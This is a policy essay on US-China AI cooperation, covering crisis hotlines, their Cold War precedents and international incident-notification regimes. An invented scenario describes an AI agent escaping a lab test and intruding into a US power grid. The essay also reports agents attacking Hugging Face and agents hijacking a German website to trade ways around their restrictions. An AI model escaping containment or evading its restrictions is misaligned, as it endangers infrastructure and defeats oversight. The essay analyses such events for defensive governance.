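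Both governments still favour open models, but each sees dangers in them. China warned in its 2025 safety framework that open models make it easier for misuse to spread, as Knight and Singer point out. The United States does not restrict American open models, but its testing agency publishes the weaknesses of Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend working together on safeguards that are harder to remove, rather than pressing China to abandon open release. Making such safeguards remains an unsolved technical problem.

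Xiao instead proposes deciding which models to publish by their capabilities. Developers could publish models that offer general reasoning or help with programming, but restrict those with a proven ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But one model may do all of these things, and a developer can't publish only the harmless part of its parameters. The developer could try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, release the model in stages or keep it closed.

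Chinese industry has moved some way towards this position. Tse and colleagues, from the research organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, argue that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open releases than for closed ones, because fewer safeguards remain after an open release. This advice is voluntary, and a company that followed it alone could lose users to a less careful competitor. A limit that both governments applied to their own developers would reduce that disadvantage, but they would need a way to compare results without showing each other their test questions.

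Such limits would not affect models that people have already downloaded. The two countries have to counter misuse of those models with defences that don't depend on the model refusing harmful requests, such as repaired software, checks on DNA orders, and banks that confirm unusual payments.

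## Channels for communicating in a crisis

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets officials of two governments reach each other at any hour about an event that is still unfolding. It may be a telephone, an encrypted text link or a pair of offices with someone always on duty. A regular dialogue, such as the one He Lifeng and Bessent lead, follows an agreed schedule and agenda. Routine incident reports describe events that are mostly over, so they can be useful even a week late, but a crisis message is useful only if it arrives before the receiving government decides what happened and how to respond.

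### What the two governments agreed

Each government's list of results from September 2026 covers the incident channel in one sentence. The headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither government's text mentions a telephone, the two leaders or emergencies.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that US officials at the New York talks originally proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. That proposal was somewhat narrower than the final texts, which refer only to "incidents". The article treats the result as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival easier to understand, because it limits neither side's AI and has no enforcement or verification.

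On 10 November Bessent described a direct channel through which either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The words "direct", "serious" and "swiftly" were new, as was the restriction to the notifying government's own models. Bessent was speaking only for the American side.

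| Question | September texts | Bessent on 10 November | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | "Incidents" | Serious incidents involving the sender's models | What counts as serious, and whether a victim may ask a question |
| Who answers? | Nothing | Nothing | Which office, at what rank, and whether anyone is there at night |
| How fast? | Nothing | Swiftly | Deadlines for sending and for replying |
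| What follows? | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, investigate or stop the activity |

Limiting messages to those about the sender's own models could cause trouble, because a government that finds an unexplained intruder in its networks usually doesn't know whose model it is and needs a way to ask.

It is also unclear who should answer a call. The Treasury leads the dialogue on the American side, but a finance ministry is not an obvious contact for an emergency involving a power grid. No channel was working by mid-November, and Asia Society warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

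### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An annex set out the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end.

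The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. It carried teleprinter messages rather than speech, which gave both sides time to translate and made misunderstandings less likely. Operators tested it every hour, so they would have quickly noticed a fault or a refusal to respond.

The Moscow-Washington hotline was first put to serious use in June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Lyndon Johnson on the first morning of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that US carrier aircraft were flying towards it only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. An AI channel would serve a very similar purpose.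 But two days later Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on which events required them to contact each other, and named the hotline as the main route for urgent messages. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and had to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. The agreement therefore covered both what a government had done and what it had detected, while Bessent's description of the AI channel does not cover both.

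There is little public record of the agreement being used in emergencies, and it arguably didn't cover a mistake inside a government's own computers. One of the best-known false alarms was a mistake of this kind. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into American warning computers, which displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error within minutes, but Washington doesn't appear to have told Moscow. After the press reported the error, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter about the danger. The false AI report about a Chinese cargo ship in 2026 was the same kind of mistake, and it too became public through journalists.

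Before the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. Under the agreement, the two navies were to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and reviewed them at yearly meetings.

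Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Naval officers on both sides had good reason to maintain the agreement because their own crews were at risk. The agreement did less to prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow regarded those waters as its own, and the agreement offered little help there because it covered the high seas.

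The crisis channel closest to AI in subject dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia agreed to send urgent messages about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. On 31 October 2016, Washington used this channel to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election, and Moscow gave a noncommittal reply. The channel worked as designed, but better communication could correct little because Moscow was not acting on a misunderstanding.

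### Ships and telephones between Washington and Beijing

In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for yearly meetings, working groups, and special meetings when both sides want them. It isn't an emergency line, and it didn't set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. The two militaries agreed on such rules only in 2014.

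Its first big test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days after they made an emergency landing. The special meeting to discuss the collision took place in Guam in September, long after other officials had settled the crisis.

China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. The arrangement has lasted for more than a quarter of a century, but the talks stopped when the risk of an incident was unusually high.

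The defence telephone link has connected the two countries' defence ministries since 2008. One side requests a call and the other decides whether to accept it. In Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling*, Rush Doshi, a former China director at the National Security Council, recalls that Chinese officials didn't answer the line during the balloon incident of 2023. He says the same of the EP-3 collision, but that happened in 2001, before the link existed. The unanswered calls that year came from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, who spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by other means. Doshi's broader worry still holds, since in both cases Americans urgently wanted to talk and Chinese officials did not.

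### The balloon

On 28 January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska, then drifted across Canada and the continental United States. The Pentagon announced on 2 February that it was tracking a surveillance balloon. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that winds had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

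Immediately afterwards the Pentagon requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Three days later the Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, said that China had declined and that lines of communication between the two militaries were particularly important at such moments. On 9 February Tan Kefei, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, confirmed that Beijing had turned down the call. He said that the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks because it had used force against a civilian airship.

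Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call. Both governments' own accounts describe a refusal. Adding staff can fix a line that goes unanswered because nobody is there, but it wouldn't have changed this refusal, which was political.

Beijing's explanation also proved partly believable. In September 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said high winds had probably pushed the balloon off its route. He still called it a spy balloon, but said it had collected no intelligence. Chinese officials had apparently told the truth about the route but not about the purpose. A government explaining an escaped AI agent might similarly be tempted to admit the escape but hide what the agent was for.

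The record includes some successes. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. Milley called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that none was coming, and Li took the call. In September 2024, China gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that Beijing communicates more readily when it hasn't just been embarrassed in public. It may therefore be less willing to communicate about an AI incident that becomes news before the two governments exchange a first message.

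### Designs for the new channel

The proposal by Godek and Elmgren, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats emergency messages as one job of a permanent body. Their US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would have four functions:

1. develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
3. set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
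4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the maritime consultations. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and smaller groups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The proposal would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to existing defence channels, including the telephone link. Communication during a clash between drones would then depend on that link, which Beijing declined to use in 2023.

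Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents instead, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A new line wouldn't change who in Beijing decides whether to take a call, but the two sides could at least write new rules for it. With either design, officials may not know in the first hour whether an incident is military or civilian, so one office on each side should receive every urgent message and pass it on.

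Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasize regular contact before anything goes wrong. The Soviet-American record supports them. Hourly tests kept both sides familiar with the hotline, and yearly meetings let naval officers get to know their counterparts. If a line is used only for disasters, any call on it is alarming. But a habit of talking doesn't guarantee that the talks will continue. Beijing cancelled the maritime consultations in 2022, after they had given American and Chinese officers more than two decades of practice.

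A Chinese list of priorities appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, soon after the September summit. The financial news site Wallstreetcn republished it as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?"). It calls for common categories and grades of risk, agreed notification rules, and a broader framework for governing AI in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The notification rules would set out which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to do so.

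Most of these are questions the September texts left open, which suggests that someone close to the talks knew how much was missing. According to the account, people involved in the Chinese negotiations blamed a lack of time and planned to take up specific problems in November. Given what happened in 2023, it is surprising that a Chinese state outlet wants consequences for failing to report, though the article doesn't specify any. Neither government is likely to accept a penalty, but each might accept a duty to explain at the next meeting why it had stayed silent.

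### A call about a power grid

The following incident is invented. At 2 p.m. on a winter Friday in Washington, which is 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, engineers at an American electricity company find an intruder in the network that controls its substations. So far it has only read settings. The intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a test at a laboratory in Hangzhou, but neither government knows this yet.

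**Detection.** The engineers cut the substations off from the rest of the network and call federal cyber officials. By 4 p.m. analysts have traced the agent to servers in Singapore that the laboratory rents. This stage could easily go wrong. The company might take the intruder for an ordinary criminal and tell nobody for days. The trail might also end at the rented servers, or lead to someone who had rented them in the laboratory's name.

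An American duty officer now needs permission to contact Beijing. Intelligence agencies may want to watch the intruder first, and other officials may want to prepare sanctions. If a cabinet member has to settle the disagreement on a Friday afternoon, the message may not go out until Saturday. A rule written in advance could let the duty officer immediately send a standard question whenever an intruder is active in a power, hospital or nuclear network and the evidence points to China.

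A Chinese officer who receives a crisis message has to know that it comes from the US government, because a third party could fake a telephone call with a cloned voice to provoke a clash. Written messages on a dedicated encrypted link are harder to fake, particularly if both sides use codes that they change at each test. The link must not depend on the networks under attack, or it could fail during the crisis. The officer confirms receipt without commenting on the contents. If Chinese rules require a senior official's approval even for that, a message that arrives overnight gets no reply until morning in Beijing.

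In its first message, Washington tells Beijing that an intruder has been active in an electricity network since 2 p.m. and gives the addresses of the servers in Singapore. It asks whether Beijing knows about the intrusion and can stop it, and says when it will send the next message. It makes no accusation and doesn't explain how analysts traced the agent.

According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Jiang's hotline would let the other side say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. At dawn on a Saturday, "under investigation" is the honest answer, but a government that had ordered the attack and wanted more time would say the same. Beijing can make its answer more useful by adding a promise that Washington can check, such as replying at 5:30 that it is investigating and will have the servers shut down by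 7.

Engineers from both sides then join the exchange. The laboratory says which machines the agent entered, whether it copied itself elsewhere and whether it left any way back in. The laboratory stops the agent at 6:40, and the electricity company sees the activity end. If the agent had been halfway through changing a substation's settings, stopping it abruptly could have caused a blackout, so the engineers need to agree on the order of steps. The laboratory might also conceal part of the story from its own government, which would then unknowingly pass on a false account.

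**Closing review.** Both governments confirm in writing that they consider the incident over, and a month later their officials compare timelines. They find that stopping the agent took four hours and forty minutes, and that more than half that time passed before Washington contacted Beijing. The review could fail because both sides would rather forget an embarrassing event. It could also fail if Washington punishes the laboratory based on facts Beijing volunteered. Washington might have good grounds for doing so, but Beijing would probably volunteer less next time.

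### When one side stays silent or lies

Refusing a call lets Beijing show displeasure and leaves the caller worried about what comes next. US officials have also described a Chinese argument that crisis lines encourage the US to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. On this view, an unreliable line is useful because it makes the Americans more careful.

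The design of the channel can reduce the harm from such silence. In 2023 Washington asked for a conversation between ministers, which Beijing could refuse without learning what Austin wanted to say. A written message arrives even if nobody wants to discuss it. If duty officers routinely confirm receipt, doing so carries no political meaning, and Beijing can still express its anger by refusing the ministers' call. Frequent tests would show whether a technical fault had caused a silence. None of this helps if Beijing orders its duty officers to stop responding. But silence in a real accident can make an innocent government look guilty, so Beijing would have a reason to keep them responding.

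Governments can also use a working channel to deceive each other. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who served as a private channel to the Kennedy family, passed on assurances that Moscow was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. In fact, the weapons included nuclear missiles that could reach American cities. Bolshakov may not have known this, and his evident sincerity may have made the assurances more convincing.

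A sensible rule would be never to delay defence because of a message. In the power-grid example, the company isolated its substations before anyone contacted Beijing, and it should keep them isolated until its own engineers have checked them. A reassuring message should affect only the decision whether to retaliate, which can usually wait. If the reassurance proves false, the government that believed it will have lost some time but won't have left its grid open to attack.

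### When one side uses the line to spy

Every question a government sends gives the other side some information. Beijing would learn from Washington's first message that American analysts needed less than three hours to find the agent and trace it to Singapore. A government could also invent an incident and ask about it to see how quickly the other side answers and how much it already knows.

Standard forms and fixed response times limit what each side can learn about the other from a crisis channel. If officers always confirm receipt after 15 minutes, even when they are ready after two, the delay doesn't show how quickly they could have replied. Sharing technical details reveals more, because a list of server addresses would tell government hackers that someone has found them. They would usually learn that anyway when the victim disconnected them, so sharing the list often gives away little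 extra. But if the victim is still secretly watching the intruder, Washington would have to choose between asking its question and keeping the surveillance secret, whatever procedure the channel used.

### When events move too fast for a call

According to expert proposals described by The Straits Times, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Jiang also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. In an example from BOL News, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates.

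A hotline can't interrupt that exchange. If an American defence system had struck back at the servers in Singapore within seconds, the two governments would have had two attacks to explain by the time either sent a message, one of them in a third country. The governments could prevent this more effectively by setting their defensive systems to isolate intruders without striking back. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments followed this rule, machines could still defend at full speed, and the people deciding on retaliation would have time to send a message and read the answer.

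Many AI incidents also last longer than the software's speed suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted very quickly, but their attack lasted a weekend. Even an exchange as slow as the one in the power-grid example would have been fast enough to affect a decision about how to respond.

Nuclear command is much harder. A president who thinks missiles are on the way may have ten minutes or less to decide, so an exchange of messages that takes four hours would be useless. Officials could prepare a short warning in both languages in advance, saying that an AI system has malfunctioned and that no attack is under way, and let a duty officer send it at once. This would work only if the officer knew about the malfunction and the other side believed the warning while its own screens showed something else. Keeping autonomous agents out of nuclear command systems is much better protection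 than sending a fast message after one gets in.

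## Risk notification through international bodies

In the power-grid example, the escaped AI agent ran on rented servers in Singapore, but only the US and Chinese governments exchanged messages. Singapore's government would have wanted to know too, as would the government of any country whose power companies used the same vulnerable equipment. Under notification, the fifth of Xiao's matters, an international body would pass one government's message on to the others.

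A central body is much simpler than a separate line between every pair of governments, because 196 countries would need 19,110 such lines but only 196 to a single office. Reporting to such a body can also carry less political risk. A Chinese official who tells Washington about an accident at a Chinese laboratory may seem to colleagues to be helping a rival. Reporting the same facts to an international agency, under a rule that applies to every member, would probably attract less suspicion, even though Washington would still read them.

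Notifying many countries through an international body is slower than using a bilateral line, because the body has to receive, check and translate the message before passing it on. The notice is also much more likely to leak. If each of 196 governments had a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. A government should therefore write such a notice as if it were public, and use a bilateral line for anything more sensitive.

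### The nuclear-accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination and Swedish officials asked where it came from. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force about a month later.

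The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA. The convention sets no limit in hours for "forthwith".

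The state then "promptly" sends fuller information, including the facility involved, the "assumed or established cause", the weather, and any protective measures outside the site. It need only send the information it has at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. It can mark these details as confidential. Each state names a contact point that is always available.

This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. The declarations collected in Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, show that India called this a serious defect. India ratified anyway because the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, had promised to report such accidents voluntarily. Both the United States and China accepted the legal duty to notify but opted out of the convention's binding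 dispute procedures, under which a court or arbitrator could decide whether they had fulfilled that duty.

The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. But it depends on states admitting their accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident that could explain it. Two years later, a large group of scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak nuclear complex is. Russia denied any accident there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so a government could also have argued that the duty to notify never applied.

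### The health regulations and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations have a more precise trigger for notification. They were adopted in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and entered into force in 2007. According to the European Commission, they bind 196 countries, but that count predates the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026.

Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

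1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* has the British contact office seek the health department's approval before reporting even a confirmed case of a listed disease.

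The 24-hour notification period starts only after officials have assessed the event, so a government can delay its notice by assessing slowly. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment as well, as did Russia and Malaysia in slightly different words (WHO, 2023). The amended article on notification, reproduced by the Council of the EU, doesn't include this limit, though another part of the regulations calls for countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

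The dispute over COVID-19 was largely about this early period. On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission posted a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia on its website, where WHO's office in China found it. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January. Several Chinese laboratories soon had the virus's genome, but nobody published it until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai did so without official permission. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

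The first Trump administration accused China of concealing the COVID-19 outbreak and WHO of helping it do so. Beijing replied that it had regularly informed WHO and other countries, including the United States, from 3 January 2020. In 2021 an independent panel that WHO had set up found that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully that January. It also thought WHO could have declared an international emergency about a week sooner. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China met the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO, because only Chinese officials know when they first had enough information to judge the event.

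Governments also have reasons not to report promptly. In November 2021, South Africa quickly told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science. A country that reported an AI accident could similarly find other countries banning its models. Chinese officials would have particular reason to worry, since Bessent has already called Chinese models dangerous.

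### What could carry over to AI

Several features of the two systems would suit AI.

| Feature | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may matter to another country | Certain diseases, or two of four questions | An AI agent entering a foreign system without permission, or two of four questions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | 24 hours after discovery, even if the cause is unknown |
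| First message | What happened, when and where | What officials know about the event | What happened, which systems are at risk and how to protect them |
| Later messages | Updates, which may be confidential | Continuing information | Corrections, with technical details held back until a repair exists |
| Outside evidence | Radiation monitors | Patients and virus samples abroad | Victims' records, which may be incomplete or forged |

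For AI, the fourth health question could become whether another government might mistake the event for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in did limited harm, but it would have met the test because it was unusual and the agents entered accounts on other services. A chatbot that gave one user bad medical advice would not meet it, because such errors are common and don't spread by themselves. Counting the deadline from discovery would avoid the gap in the health regulations, though a government could still lie about when it learned of the event.

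Evidence that other countries can gather for themselves is much harder to replace. Swedish workers detected Chernobyl's radiation without Moscow's help, and Thailand found a COVID-19 patient on 13 January 2020, before China had confirmed that people were infecting each other. An AI agent that nearly escapes from a laboratory leaves no evidence abroad. If an agent does escape and breaks into other computer systems, the victims may detect the break-in without knowing whose agent it was. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because outsiders can check whether a reported failure occurs in their own copies.

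Deciding whom to warn is also harder. Wind forecasts show which countries a radioactive cloud will probably reach, but users of a faulty program may be anywhere. A notice about an unrepaired flaw can also help attackers, whereas radiation readings don't help anyone cause another accident.

### Bodies that might carry the notices

| Body | Does the United States take part? | Does China take part? |
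|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | American experts are members, but the government voted against the panel's appointment | Chinese experts are members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes, at working level | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | No | Yes, as founder and host |
| International AI Safety Report | Not as a backer of the 2026 edition | Yes, as a backer |
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Yes, as a founding member | Not among the founding members |

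The UN panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, according to the UN. It published its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This restraint could help the panel study past incidents, since neither government would have to fear that the panel would judge its conduct. But the panel reports only once a year, so it can't handle urgent messages.

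The UN (2026) describes the Global Dialogue as a meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. All 193 UN members could attend the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next is in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. In consultations before the first session, governments' top priority was help with building AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups prioritized safety. The dialogue could endorse a notification format, but many members would probably expect support for their own AI development in return.

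WAICO has a permanent seat in Shanghai. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN, although its founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. The Russian site Klerk.ru lists similar tasks, including sharing technology and coordinating national strategies, but does not mention incident reporting. In August, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

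The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads it, also co-chairs the UN panel. Chinese experts use the report even though the US government didn't back the latest edition. AI Safety in China notes that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in May to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. Like the UN panel, the report's writers could learn from past risk notices but couldn't act on a new one.

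The AI safety institutes have more staff with the right technical skills. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed the institutes' network in November 2024 and have tested models together. If Beijing sent notices to this network, which China did not help to found, American and allied officials would be analysing Chinese failures.

None of these bodies offers a round-the-clock contact point for AI accidents like the one the IAEA runs for nuclear accidents. The closest UN arrangement covers cyber incidents. Since May 2024, the UN has kept a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts whom governments can reach when one occurs. The United States and China both joined the consensus that created it. The directory doesn't oblige anyone to report, but governments could send AI notices to the same contacts, many of whom would have to deal with an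 attack by an AI agent anyway.

### Whether one notice could satisfy both governments

Beijing wants the UN to have a central role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun repeated this after the September summit and also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance. Chinese scholars have suggested how to combine the two. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the US-China statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and take it to the UN, AI Safety in China reports. Cai Cuihong of Fudan supports mutual incident reporting but says that China wouldn't accept a system defined by the United States alone and that developing countries must have a part.

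Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. His administration had rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations on similar grounds in July 2025, saying they threatened American sovereignty. But that same month it joined the consensus on the final report of the UN's cyber talks, which kept the contact directory going. The administration apparently objects much more to an international body with authority over Americans than to a contact directory.

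A voluntary notice would probably be acceptable to both governments. It wouldn't limit what anyone can build, require permission to release a model, or lead to inspections. If the two governments wrote the rules together and sent notices through the UN contacts, Beijing could say that the UN and developing countries had a role. The 1986 convention suggests that both governments can accept even a binding duty if no court can enforce it, though the US accepted that duty under a different administration.

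A binding duty would be much harder to accept now. AI companies have no specific federal duty to report safety incidents, so an international promise to report all serious ones would put pressure on Washington to regulate those companies. The White House could reasonably see the promise as an indirect form of regulation. It would be easier to promise to pass on only the serious incidents that the government already knows about. This would miss many accidents, but it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

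Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion in July doubted the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. The two countries could therefore test a notification form on their own channel before offering it to others. Smaller countries might reasonably resent receiving a finished text, since they are the ones a wider system would add.

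### Rival bodies and a shared format

Risk notification could easily become a contest for influence. Beijing might send its notices to WAICO while Washington sent its own to allies. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO just before the APEC summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The same report describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and chip supply chains. No G7 or EU country had signed the WAICO agreement when The Business Times published *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

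Governments can use such a body to make accusations, as happened at WAICO's first summit. An Iranian official said in Beijing that the United States and Israel had used AI in a war that killed 168 pupils at an Iranian school, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Whether or not the charge is true, an American official who saw that meeting would hesitate to report an American AI failure to WAICO. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia claims that Washington is using the bilateral talks to push global AI rules that serve its own interests, Asia Times reports.

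An international body could also favour its members by warning them of a danger first. Suppose WAICO's members learned on Monday how to protect themselves from a faulty Chinese open-weight model, and everyone else learned on Thursday. A hospital in Ohio that had downloaded the model would be exposed for three more days because of a diplomatic dispute.

Weather agencies avoid much of this problem by issuing warnings in a shared format, the Common Alerting Protocol. It has standard fields for how urgent, severe and certain a danger is, whether the message is a new alert, an update or a cancellation, and whether it is real or a test. The World Meteorological Organization gathers national agencies' warnings on one website, as its *Meteorological cooperation to enhance global multi-hazard alert systems (GMAS)* explains, but the agencies still decide what to issue. Washington and Beijing could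 likewise agree on and publish a standard form for AI risk notices, so that WAICO, the UN contacts and the safety institutes could all read the same notice without either government having to join the other's organisation.

The form would need a sponsor acceptable to both governments. Tanner and colleagues describe efforts to encourage wider use of the OECD's categories for AI incidents, but China is not a member and might object to the OECD's name. The two governments could copy the useful fields into a text of their own, or develop one through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which both belong. Both also belong to APEC. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) quotes Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials' meetings, as saying that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, with a focus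 on safe and responsible use. APEC's economic officials could try the form on fraud or faulty commercial software, where a notice would cause less alarm.

A shared format would not make governments report AI accidents. Weather agencies have little reason to hide a storm, since nobody blames them for it and people will soon see it anyway, but an AI accident may be embarrassing and invisible from abroad. The format would at least let a country that found an escaped AI system in its networks send the same kind of notice as the country whose laboratory had lost control of it. Other governments could then protect their networks before the two countries had agreed on who was responsible.

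## Objections to the agenda as a whole

Some critics in both capitals reject limited cooperation altogether, whichever of the five matters it concerns. The argument they have to answer can be set out in four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. Governments handle these harms worse when they have poor information about them.
3. A narrow exchange between Washington and Beijing would improve that information.
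4. The exchange would cost neither government much.

If all four are true, each government has good reason to take part in the exchange unless it would displace something better. Hardly anyone denies that AI can cause harm across borders. Most of the disagreement is about whether an exchange would work, what its downsides would be and what it might displace.

### Whose danger it is

In a clear case of harm crossing a border, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, 2026) describes how the agents posted about 18,000 messages there, exchanging ways to get around their restrictions. Faults can also spread when people download a model and build on it. Roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting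 America's Version of It*.

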